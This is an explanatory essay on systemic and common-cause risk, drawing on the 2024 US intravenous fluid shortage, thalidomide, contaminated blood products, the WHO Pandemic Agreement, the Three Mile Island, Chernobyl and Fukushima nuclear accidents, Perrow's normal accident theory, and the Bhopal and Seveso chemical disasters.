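In late September 2024, flooding from Hurricane Helene shut a North Carolina factory owned by the medical company Baxter. The factory supplied about 60 per cent of the intravenous fluids used in the United States, according to *Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage* (Johnson, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals drip these fluids into patients' veins to treat conditions ranging from dehydration to septic shock.

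Gorgens, Alshadad and colleagues (2026), in *The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage*, surveyed critical care specialists about the shortage's effects. Of the 17 who replied, 11 said their hospitals had limited which patients could have fluids, and five said theirs had cancelled elective operations. None of their hospitals cancelled urgent surgery or ran out completely. About half had a backup supplier, but none got enough from it to end the shortage. A backup supplier can replace one hospital's missing order, but it can't supply every hospital in the country at once. The researchers had contacted 200 people, so with only 17 replies the percentages mean little, but the replies do show how the backups failed.

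Rationing fluids harmed patients less than might be expected. Johnson and colleagues studied 15,847 admissions at the University of Utah's hospital. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the hospital cut its use from 5.5 bags of fluid per admission to 3.5. Death rates did not change significantly, and patients went home slightly sooner, although the odds of acute kidney injury rose by about a tenth. Much of the routine use had evidently been unnecessary. But the hospital was large and well organised, and it still gave fluids freely in emergencies. A small hospital with fewer staff to manage the rationing might have done worse.

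### Which cases are systemic

The working test for systemic risk requires a system with a function that people depend on, a link between failures, and harm well beyond the first failure.

| Case | Function that failed or weakened | Link | Systemic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Hospital care, schooling, trade | Contagion, common exposure and amplifying feedback | Yes |
| Thalidomide | None, since other medicines remained available | Common exposure | No |
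| Pooled clotting factor | Safe treatment for bleeding disorders | Common exposure through shared plasma | Yes |
| Antibiotic resistance | Treatment of bacterial infections | Contagion, and reliance on the same drugs | Yes, but slowly |
| Fluid shortage of 2024 | Supply of intravenous fluids | Common exposure to one factory | Yes, but with limited harm |

Thalidomide is the most debatable case. It killed or injured far more people than the fluid shortage did, and so many countries let the drug through that one could argue the drug safety system failed. But that argument would make almost any dangerous product systemic. The comparison with blood is more helpful, because women could stop taking a sedative without losing anything essential, whereas people with haemophilia needed some clotting treatment, and the method of making it had contaminated most of the supply.

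Like climate change, antibiotic resistance is a difficult case for the test because it has no obvious first failure. It passes more easily than climate change, however, because resistant bacteria spread from person to person and can kill people who have never misused an antibiotic.

### Drug approval and donor screening

Thalidomide changed how governments approve medicines. The United States largely escaped the disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly refused to approve the drug. In 1962, Congress passed a law that required companies to prove that a drug worked and ended automatic approval when the FDA did not object in time. Britain set up a drug safety committee in 1963 and a system for doctors to report side effects in 1964.

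The older law that Kelsey had relied on already required evidence of safety, so the 1962 law may not deserve the credit for preventing another thalidomide. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better. Other economists disputed how much of the decline was due to the law. Still, hardly anyone now proposes selling new medicines with as little testing as thalidomide had.

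Trials done before a drug is approved can miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74 per cent chance of missing it completely. If 10 million people then take the drug, about 1,000 will suffer it. Regulators therefore have to keep monitoring a drug after they approve it.

Blood services in Britain began screening all donations for HIV in October 1985 and for hepatitis C in September 1991. Screening has made such infections very rare in countries that do it properly, but it can only detect viruses for which a test exists. Heating clotting factor concentrate could have offered broader protection. The Infected Blood Inquiry concludes that manufacturers could probably have at least partly inactivated hepatitis viruses by 1980 or 1981, without new technology, if the government had funded the research earlier. With rare exceptions, the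 same treatment would have made the concentrate free of active HIV before anyone knew the virus existed.

The inquiry also blamed officials for waiting for conclusive proof that blood could transmit AIDS when they should have asked whether there was a real risk. It found that they delayed screening to work out which test was best, even though several would have been reasonably effective. People were receiving infected blood during the delays, and better evidence later could not undo the harm, although waiting is appealing when a warning might be false.

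### Surveillance, supply and preparedness

Health workers used disease surveillance to eradicate smallpox, finding cases and vaccinating the people around them. They also contained SARS in 2003, partly because patients were most infectious after they became visibly ill. COVID-19 often spread before people had symptoms, which made the same approach much harder. Governments still had a warning, since Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. An independent panel that reviewed the response called February 2020 a "lost month" because so many governments waited.

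The record on medical supply is poor. Hurricane Maria damaged three Baxter fluid factories in Puerto Rico in 2017, as Gorgens and colleagues report, and seven years later another hurricane caused another national shortage. Recovery in 2024 depended on restarting the damaged factory. Baxter told customers in *U.S. IV Products* (2025) that nine of the factory's ten production lines had restarted by 13 January. The FDA declared the saline shortage over on 8 August 2025, according to Rural Health Info Center's *FDA Declares End to National IV Fluid Injection Shortage* (2025). In *A Statement from FDA Commissioner Marty Makary, M.D., M.P.H*, Makary, then the agency's commissioner, credited expanded manufacturing, temporary imports and longer expiry dates. These measures helped, but imports and longer expiry dates do not stop one factory from dominating the market again.

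Before 2020, researchers had also tried to score how ready each country was for an epidemic. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first of 195 countries and Britain second. The United States later recorded more than a million COVID-19 deaths. In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries and found that such scores had no meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people was more closely associated with lower infection rates.

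Defenders of the index make two arguments. The first is that rich countries with high scores tend to have older populations and to count deaths more completely, so they look worse than they should. In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, adjusted for both problems and found that countries with higher scores did have fewer excess deaths. The second argument is that the index measures what a country could do, not whether its leaders will do it. The 2019 edition had rated the United States poorly on access to healthcare and public confidence in government. The first argument is stronger because it can be checked. Defenders could blame bad leadership for almost any failed prediction, unless someone can measure the quality of leadership beforehand.

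### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's member states adopted the first Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025). The United States did not take part in the final negotiations. According to Think Global Health, an online magazine, the agreement is the first to oblige countries to work towards making medical products in more places, which would address the weakness that Hurricane Helene exposed.

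The WHO Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they have agreed an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Under this arrangement, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers that used them would share the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. The agreement mentions a manufacturers' share of 20 per cent of production during a pandemic, at least half of it donated. After the annex is agreed, the agreement will need 60 ratifications to enter into force, the news site MyJoyOnline reports.

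Negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that at their September meeting they were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential. They aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November.

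The annex may also give poorer countries too little leverage. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing from the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, argues that threatening to withhold a pathogen or its sequence is a weak threat because manufacturers can often get it elsewhere. Tracking who used which sequence may also be impractical. Love would instead impose the duty to share when a company applies to sell its product, since governments control that step. This would be easier to enforce, but the governments with the most valuable markets would have to agree to use their power for other countries' benefit, and in 2020 and 2021 many of them bought up vaccines for their own populations first.

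## Tight coupling and common-cause failure: nuclear accidents

When a flood at one factory left American hospitals short of fluids in 2024, backup suppliers were little help because every hospital turned to them at once. Nuclear engineers have long tried to prevent a similar problem, in which a single event disables several safeguards together. A reactor needs those safeguards even after it shuts down, because fission products keep decaying and giving off heat. The heat starts at 6 or 7 per cent of full power and is still about half a per cent a day later, which is enough to melt the fuel if cooling stops.

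### Defence in depth

Nuclear regulators require "defence in depth", which means several layers of protection, each able to work if the others fail. In most reactors, metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the core and a containment building encloses the vessel. Emergency pumps can replace lost cooling water, and diesel generators can run the pumps if the electricity grid fails.

Suppose a generator fails to start 1 time in 100. If two generators fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But a flood or a bad batch of fuel could stop both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If q is the chance that one generator fails, and β is the share of failures whose cause disables every generator, the chance that all n generators fail is

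βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

| Generators | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The term βq is 1 in 1,000 here, and extra generators don't reduce it. The formulas for insurance and bank losses had a floor for the same reason. With two generators, halving β would lower the chance of total failure to about 1 in 1,700, a much larger reduction than a third generator would bring. A plant can lower β by putting its generators on different floors, buying different models or having different crews maintain them.

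Backups can also make people careless. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals in each joint of its booster rockets. Managers launched it in cold weather in 1986 partly because they trusted the second seal to hold if the first failed. The first seal's failure led the second to fail too, and the shuttle broke apart (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*).

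### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the main pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the core. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the reactor then shut down automatically, pressure rose in the pipes around the core, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.

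A backup supply of water to the steam generators should have started, but NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) reported that closed valves had blocked both of its lines. Workers had closed the valves for a routine test and forgotten to reopen them. This was a small common-cause failure, since one maintenance lapse disabled both lines.

The operators did not know that the relief valve was open. Their indicator showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. They also had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure. That level was rising even as the core lost water. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water.

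The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, and more than a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes. About half the core melted. The containment kept almost all the radioactive material inside. The NRC estimates that the 2 million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

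### Why Perrow called such accidents normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow first made the argument in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and developed it in the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. It has three premises:

1. In some systems, small failures combine in ways that operators cannot foresee or understand at the time.
2. Some systems are tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly and rigidly that people cannot catch errors in time.
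3. A system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however well people manage it.

"Normal" here means built into the system, not frequent. In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow concludes that if such a system could kill hundreds of people at once, its owners should abandon it, shrink it or redesign it.

### Failures that combine unexpectedly

Perrow contrasts an assembly line, where a fault in the middle stays there, with a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. In the plant, a fault can affect seemingly unrelated equipment. Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Each was easy to handle on its own, and three had happened before. Operators had trained only for accidents the designers had anticipated, usually with a single main cause. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that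 more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputes even this example, attributing the accident to management failures, especially in passing on information. There had been clear warnings. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the fault before it did any damage, partly because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of capacity. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, urged the company to warn its other customers. The company sent no new instructions until after the accident at Three Mile Island, 13 months later.

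Perrow knew about the memo and replied that warnings stand out only after an accident. The NRC was receiving about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year. Some of Babcock & Wilcox's experts also feared that the proposed instructions would cause a different problem. The new instructions did prove dangerous at another plant a few months after the accident, and the company had to revise them.

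This is a good defence of an official who overlooks one report among thousands, but a poor one of a manufacturer whose own engineer had described this mistake and whose staff kept asking for an answer. The premise holds for the operators on shift, who could not make sense of what was happening, as Perrow says, but not for the industry as a whole, because other people in it could have told them beforehand.

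Critics also object that Perrow's categories are vague. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that the theory's poorly defined concepts make it unclear which accidents it covers, and that it covers very few in any case. Leveson and colleagues quote a footnote in which Perrow admits that his ratings for complexity and coupling may partly reflect how often each kind of system had accidents. If so, using the ratings to explain the accidents would be circular. Leveson and colleagues add that Perrow rated whole industries, although two plants in the same industry can have very different designs.

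They also argue that the ratings predict accidents badly. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous group, yet airliners seldom crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He put mining in a safer group, but mining accidents have killed many people. These examples count against Perrow's theory less than they seem to, because it concerns only accidents in which several failures interact, and he attributed most mining accidents to the failure of a single part. But this restriction strengthens Hopkins's complaint that the theory explains very little.

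### Too little time to intervene

Perrow's example of a loosely coupled system is a university. If a lecturer falls ill, someone else can teach the class or the students can take it next term. A reactor has much less slack. In the Babcock & Wilcox design, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in designs by other companies.

Those figures also support the engineer Nancy Leveson and her co-authors, who argue that coupling is largely a choice. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors to leave time to correct mistakes. Perrow used the same example and described Canadian reactors as more forgiving than American ones, though less efficient. Both sides therefore agree that designers can loosen a system's coupling by giving up some efficiency, but they disagree about how often companies will accept that trade-off.

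Three Mile Island is a weak example of tight coupling, because the operators had more than two hours to close a backup valve and stop the leak. They did not know about the leak, so the time did not help until someone understood the problem. According to Perrow, a person who arrived about two hours into the accident recognised what the others had missed, and half the core was saved.

Perrow also sees a conflict over who should be in charge, because tight coupling calls for quick central decisions while complexity calls for decisions by the people closest to the equipment. He thinks an organisation can hardly do both. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers thought good organisations do. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing. Leveson and colleagues reply that this works because calling off a landing at sea is nearly always safe. At a busy airport,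 pilots who abandoned a landing have narrowly missed planes taking off from another runway. The operators at Three Mile Island had no safe option, as far as they could tell. They believed adding water might damage the cooling system, and they did not know that holding it back would damage the core.

### Is good management enough?

The aircraft carrier research began in the mid-1980s, according to Karlene Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley, soon joined by the psychologist Karl Weick, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. These "high-reliability organisations" put safety first, trained constantly, duplicated important jobs and studied their near misses. *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999), by Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, emphasises how people in these organisations think.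 They look for small signs of failure, distrust simple explanations, and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision.

Leveson and colleagues point out that studying only successful organisations cannot show why they succeeded, because unsuccessful ones may have had the same habits. The organisations studied also had unusual advantages. They understood their technology almost completely, it changed slowly, and safety was often their main purpose. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel a day's flying in bad weather. NASA, by contrast, put shuttle staff under schedule pressure, even giving them a screensaver that counted down to the deadline for completing the International Space Station.

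Their own approach treats accidents as failures of control. Keeping a system within safe limits requires accurate information, and accidents can happen even when every part works. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software misread normal vibration from the opening legs as a landing and switched off the engines. At Three Mile Island, the operators had to keep the core covered with water but had no instrument that measured whether it was. This approach explains the accident without making it inevitable, and it suggests a fairly cheap remedy, which is to install such an instrument. It does not entirely answer Perrow's argument, since engineers still have to work out beforehand which limits matter, and in a complex plant they may miss one.

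The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools by studying the American nuclear arsenal. It seemed a favourable case for high-reliability theory, because the armed forces had money, discipline and many backups. According to Robertson, in *BOOK REVIEWS The Limits of Safety*, Sagan's cases included the Cuban missile crisis and the 1968 crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule in Greenland. The bomber, which carried nuclear weapons, had been monitoring an early-warning radar base so that commanders could tell whether a loss of contact meant a Soviet attack or a broken cable. If it had crashed into the base, or if there had been a nuclear explosion there, the flight could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent. In *Limits of safety*, Sagan concludes that extra safety devices often produce hidden common-mode failures, in which several safeguards fail in the same way,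 and that self-interest within organisations limits what they learn from near misses.

Sagan's findings are strong evidence that backups can create new dangers, but weaker evidence that a disaster has to happen. Leveson and colleagues note that one can read the same near misses as proof of luck or of robust defences. Calling a disaster inevitable also leaves out how often it would happen. If each of 400 reactors had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown every year, there would be one every two and a half years on average. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, there would be one every 250 years. A meltdown is inevitable in both cases if the reactors run for long enough, but the yearly risk to people living nearby is 100 times higher in the first.

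So Perrow's third premise is true only in a sense that does little to settle the argument. The President's Commission was "convinced that an accident like Three Mile Island was eventually inevitable", but it reached that conclusion "given all the above deficiencies" in training, procedures and control-room design, and a company can correct those deficiencies.

### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident happened during a safety test. Engineers wanted to know whether the turbine could run the cooling pumps as it slowed down after a loss of outside power, until the diesel generators started. On 25 April 1986, operators began reducing the power of the fourth reactor. Then grid controllers asked them to keep it running at half power, which delayed the test by about nine hours. *Recap of Chernobyl accident causes* (Johnson, 2019) lists this delay among the causes. The delay allowed xenon, a gas that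 absorbs neutrons and so slows the chain reaction, to build up in the core.

When the operators resumed, the power fell almost to zero. To raise it again, they pulled out most of the control rods, which also absorb neutrons. The reactor was now in a state that its designers knew to be dangerous. In this Soviet design, called the RBMK, the cooling water absorbed some neutrons, while blocks of graphite kept the reaction going. If the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so the power rose and boiled more water. Engineers call this a positive void effect, and it is the kind of feedback called amplifying in finance.

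The test began just after 1.23 a.m. on 26 April. About half a minute later, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent all the rods back into the core. But the graphite sections at the rods' lower ends pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the absorbing sections arrived, so the shutdown system increased the power for a few seconds. The log in Nuclear Engineering International records alarms for a rapid rise in power three seconds after the button was pressed. Explosions then destroyed the reactor.

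Experts still disagree about what started the power surge at Chernobyl. One explanation is that the pumps slowed and the water began to boil before anyone pressed the shutdown button. Another is that the control rods started the surge. The plant's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, attributes the surge to the rods.

The official view of who was responsible also changed. In August 1986 Soviet officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the operators had broken safety rules, and its advisers largely accepted this. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported that the officials also admitted design flaws. The advisers' revised report, IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), put much more weight on these flaws. A later IAEA summary lists the design of the reactor and its shutdown system first among the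 causes, along with a lack of safety culture in the organisations responsible.

Chernobyl is a much better example of tight coupling than Three Mile Island, because nobody could have intervened in the last few seconds. But Perrow does not count it as a normal accident because, he argues, designers, managers and workers all made large and avoidable mistakes. Engineers had seen the dangerous effect of the rods in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know about it. Similarly, a problem had been discovered at Davis-Besse before it led to an accident at another plant.

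### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami reached the plant and rose to about 14 metres above sea level. The main buildings stood at 10 metres, and the owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres.

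The plant had 13 emergency generators for its six reactors, and only one was still supplying power after the flood. Most stood in basements and depended on seawater pumps for cooling, so the flood disabled them together. Three were air-cooled and stood higher up, and this diversity should have protected them from the common cause. All three survived, but two were useless because the electrical panels that connected them to the reactors had flooded too. The third kept two of the reactors cool.

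The flood also ruined batteries that powered some reactors' instruments, so workers took batteries out of cars to get readings. The fuel in the three running reactors melted over the next few days. Hot metal tubes around the fuel reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which exploded in three of the reactor buildings. One of these buildings housed a fourth reactor that had no fuel in its core. Hydrogen had reached it through pipes shared with the neighbouring reactor.

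The common-cause formula would have been only as accurate as its value for β. If engineers had calculated β from ordinary breakdowns, it would not have accounted for a wave that nobody had seen at the plant. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fukushima* (2011) argues that the usual methods of estimating nuclear risk handle such events poorly.

In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but managers asked for more research instead of building defences. In 2012 the Japanese parliament's investigation called the accident man-made and said that TEPCO and its regulators should have foreseen and prevented it. PreventionWeb's *'Fukushima tragedy could have been avoided'* summarises a Carnegie Endowment study that blamed regulators for being too close to the industry. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and faced a tsunami of similar height,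 but it shut down safely, mainly because its builders had chosen higher ground.

In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow (2011) calls the disaster "commonplace" and compares it with other industrial disasters. A summary of the article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists instead describes it as the kind of unpredictable, cascading disaster that complex and tightly coupled systems produce. The first description fits better, because water flowed into basements and stopped electrical equipment, which can be explained without mysterious interactions.

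Of the three accidents, only Three Mile Island comes close to fitting Perrow's theory, and Hopkins makes a good case that even it doesn't fit. Common-cause failure applies more widely. A maintenance lapse closed both backup lines at Three Mile Island, and a flood disabled nearly all the generators at Fukushima. At Chernobyl, the shutdown system shared the weakness it was supposed to protect against, because boiling and inserting the rods both removed water from the core, which increased power.

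### Were the accidents systemic?

The answer depends on which system is meant, so it helps to separate damage to the plant, harm to the region and effects on the rest of the industry.

| | Inside the plant | In the region | Across the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Half of one core melted | No detectable effect on health | Stricter American rules and joint inspections |
| Chernobyl | One reactor destroyed; about 30 workers and firefighters died within months | About 350,000 people moved; thousands of thyroid cancers | Changes to other RBMK reactors; worldwide peer reviews |
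| Fukushima | Three cores melted | More than 150,000 people left their homes | Japan shut all its reactors; Germany brought forward its exit from nuclear power |

Failures spread inside all three plants, but a plant is only one part of an electricity system. When Three Mile Island shut down, its owner bought power from elsewhere and customers still had electricity. By the working test, that accident was not systemic, even though the repair bill was about $1 billion.

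Like a burst dam, Chernobyl was catastrophic for the people in its path, but most of the regional harm came directly from the radioactive material and not from the failure of other services. Much of the harm from Fukushima was systemic, and some of it came from the evacuation itself. The Japanese government has attributed one death there to radiation, but more than 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to the aftermath of the disaster. Many of these were old people who had to leave hospitals and nursing homes in a hurry and lost the care they relied on.

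The clearest systemic effects were on electricity supply. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan had 54 reactors, which produced more than a quarter of its power. By May 2012 none was running, although the tsunami had damaged only a few. Fourteen had restarted by the end of 2024. Reactors elsewhere in Japan had no physical link to Fukushima, but they had the same regulators, whom the public no longer trusted. Depositors in 2023 similarly stopped trusting banks that resembled Silicon Valley Bank.

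Japan bought more gas, oil and coal to replace the power from its closed reactors, and the government put the extra fuel cost at about ¥3.6 trillion for the 2013 financial year alone. Electricity became more expensive, so people heated their homes less. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that this caused about 1,280 extra deaths from cold in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014, which would be far more than the radiation has killed so far.

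Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened without the closures. They found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Germany had decided to give up nuclear power long before 2011 and had only recently postponed the date, so Fukushima affected the timing of the phase-out more than the decision itself.

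These harms count under the working test even though they came from government decisions rather than directly from the accident, because the test includes reactions that amplify the initial damage, as when banks sell assets in a panic. The first closures in Japan were reasonable, because other plants might have had the same weakness and nobody had yet checked. Keeping reactors closed for years is harder to defend if they could have passed an inspection, since the alternative sources of power were killing people too.

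### Hostages of each other

Nuclear operators have a reason to watch one another because one company's accident can close another company's reactors. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about them *Hostages of Each Other*. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of Three Mile Island, and the NRC describes it as the industry's own "policing" group. About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes staff from other utilities. It grades the plant, and the heads of the other companies learn the grade at a private meeting. The industry's insurer charges more for plants with poor grades.

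Rees describes how this worked at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. The case supports the idea that peers can discipline a company, but they succeeded only after the regulator had closed the plant.

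American plants improved greatly in the following years. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s, and reactors' output rose from less than 60 per cent of the maximum to about 90 per cent. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. No one can say how much of this is due to INPO, because every American nuclear utility joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its rules and expanded its own inspections at the same time.

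The evidence is better on commercial pressure, which Perrow expected to make accidents more likely. When some American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold many reactors to companies that earned money only when the reactors ran. In 2014 the economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the rest and found that their safety had not worsened and had improved by some measures. A reactor that breaks down earns nothing, so the profit motive can encourage safety. However, Hausman's data cover fairly minor incidents, and a company could have few of those while neglecting the risk of a rare disaster.

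Peer inspection has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant whose stuck valve had been a warning in 1977, found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the pressure. The owner had put off an inspection to keep the plant running, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak openly, but this prevents outsiders from checking its work.

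The international version, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), is weaker. Operators founded it in 1989, after Chernobyl, and it sends similar teams to plants around the world, but it often lacks the support of a strong regulator or an insurer that charges more for bad results. TEPCO was a member, so it had strong reason to fear an accident and could learn from other companies' experience. But WANO's reviews focused on how staff ran a plant and largely left out its design, including the height of its sea wall. After Fukushima, WANO extended its reviews to emergency planning and some aspects of design, and agreed to visit each plant at least every four years.

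The incentive is also incomplete, because companies that fear for their own reactors have reason to prevent an accident but not to consider all the harm it would do to people living nearby. The Japanese government's estimate for compensation, clean-up and dismantling at Fukushima reached ¥23.4 trillion in 2023, far more than TEPCO could have paid without public support.

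## Local disasters and slow accumulation: chemical hazards

An accident at a chemical plant can kill people nearby overnight, as a damaged nuclear reactor might. The deadliest happened at Bhopal, India, in 1984. Chemicals can also do worldwide harm when every factory works as intended, because small amounts keep escaping and do not break down. Examples include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which thinned the ozone layer, and PFAS, which are now in almost everyone's blood.

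### The Bhopal gas leak

Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of an American company, made pesticide at Bhopal from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a very poisonous liquid that reacts with water to produce heat and gas. According to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, planners had zoned the site for light industry, and the plant at first only mixed ingredients made elsewhere. Competition then pushed the company to make its own ingredients.

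On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank that held about 40 tonnes of MIC. A French government accident file, ARIA (2014), puts the amount of water at 500 litres. The mixture heated up, and the rising pressure opened a safety valve. According to *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1*, about 40 tonnes of MIC escaped over 90 minutes. The vapour was heavier than air, so it spread along the ground through the surrounding settlements.

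The designers had provided several safeguards, according to the engineering magazine JPT. The plant was supposed to store as little MIC as possible and to refrigerate it, which would slow any reaction. If gas still escaped, a scrubber would neutralise it with caustic soda and a flare would burn it.

None of these safety systems worked that night. *The Crime of Union Carbide*, a campaign document, quotes a technical report that managers had switched off the refrigeration in June, leaving the tank at 15–20°C instead of about 0°C, and that the flare was out of service for maintenance. The scrubber was on standby and was far too small for a release of this size anyway. The stock of MIC was also large.

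The plant was losing money, and *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* reports that managers had cut staff, training and maintenance. These cuts weakened every safeguard at once, so they were a common cause of failure, much as the flood was at Fukushima.

People still disagree about how the water got in. EBSCO's *Toxic Gas Leaks from a Union Carbide Plant in Bhopal, India* details one account, in which workers began washing out pipes at about 9.30 p.m. and water ran through connected vent lines into the tank. The Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster* reports that in March 1985 Union Carbide officials said someone might have pumped the water in deliberately, though the chairman pointed out that they had not used the word "sabotage".

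Consultants working for Union Carbide later argued that the cause was sabotage. Their evidence included a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running and signs of altered logs. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) calls this evidence circumstantial, and everyone who had been on shift disputed it. The Bhopal trial court accepted the pipe-washing account, according to BTW Media.

The answer matters for deciding who was guilty, but much less for safety. Union Carbide argued that no safety system can guard against deliberate malice, but a smaller tank would have limited the harm whoever let the water in. Large German and Japanese companies refused to keep MIC in large tanks for that reason. *Rethinking Bhopal* also discusses a recent warning to Union Carbide, an audit report of 11 September 1984 that described the danger of a runaway reaction in MIC storage at the company's West Virginia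 plant. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

Estimates of the death toll range from a few thousand to about 20,000. The first official count was 2,259, and the authorities later accepted 3,787. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000–20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. Nobody measured people's exposure at the time. Many residents also fled when the plant restarted to use up the remaining MIC, and never returned, so researchers could not follow their health. The lowest figures are almost certainly too low because they leave out people who died later, but the highest depend on judging which of those deaths the gas caused.

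### Seveso and domino effects

On Saturday 10 July 1976, a reactor at a chemical plant near Seveso in northern Italy overheated after workers had stopped it for the weekend partway through a batch. It released a cloud containing dioxin, a toxic by-product, which settled on nearby towns. Nobody died immediately, but about 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease, and thousands of animals died. Officials took more than two weeks to begin evacuating the worst-hit area, partly because they did not know what the plant could release.

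The accident led to the European Seveso Directive of 1982, as *Changes in Risk in Medium Business Plating and Paint Manufacturing Plants* notes. Companies that hold large amounts of dangerous substances have to report them to the authorities, show how they would prevent a major accident and plan for an emergency.

Later versions of the directive also cover domino effects, in which an accident at one installation causes another nearby through heat, blast or flying debris. Two weeks before Bhopal, leaking gas caught fire at a fuel depot in San Juan Ixhuatepec, near Mexico City. The fire heated neighbouring tanks until they exploded, the explosions damaged more tanks, and about 500 people died.

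This is physical contagion, and distance is the simplest defence against it. If a fire radiates heat F equally in all directions, a surface at distance d receives about F/(4πd²) per square metre. For a fire that radiates 100 megawatts, that is about 20 kilowatts per square metre at 20 metres and 5 at 40 metres. Engineers often assume that an unprotected storage tank may fail at about 15 kilowatts per square metre, so doubling the gap from 20 to 40 metres could prevent the next tank from failing.

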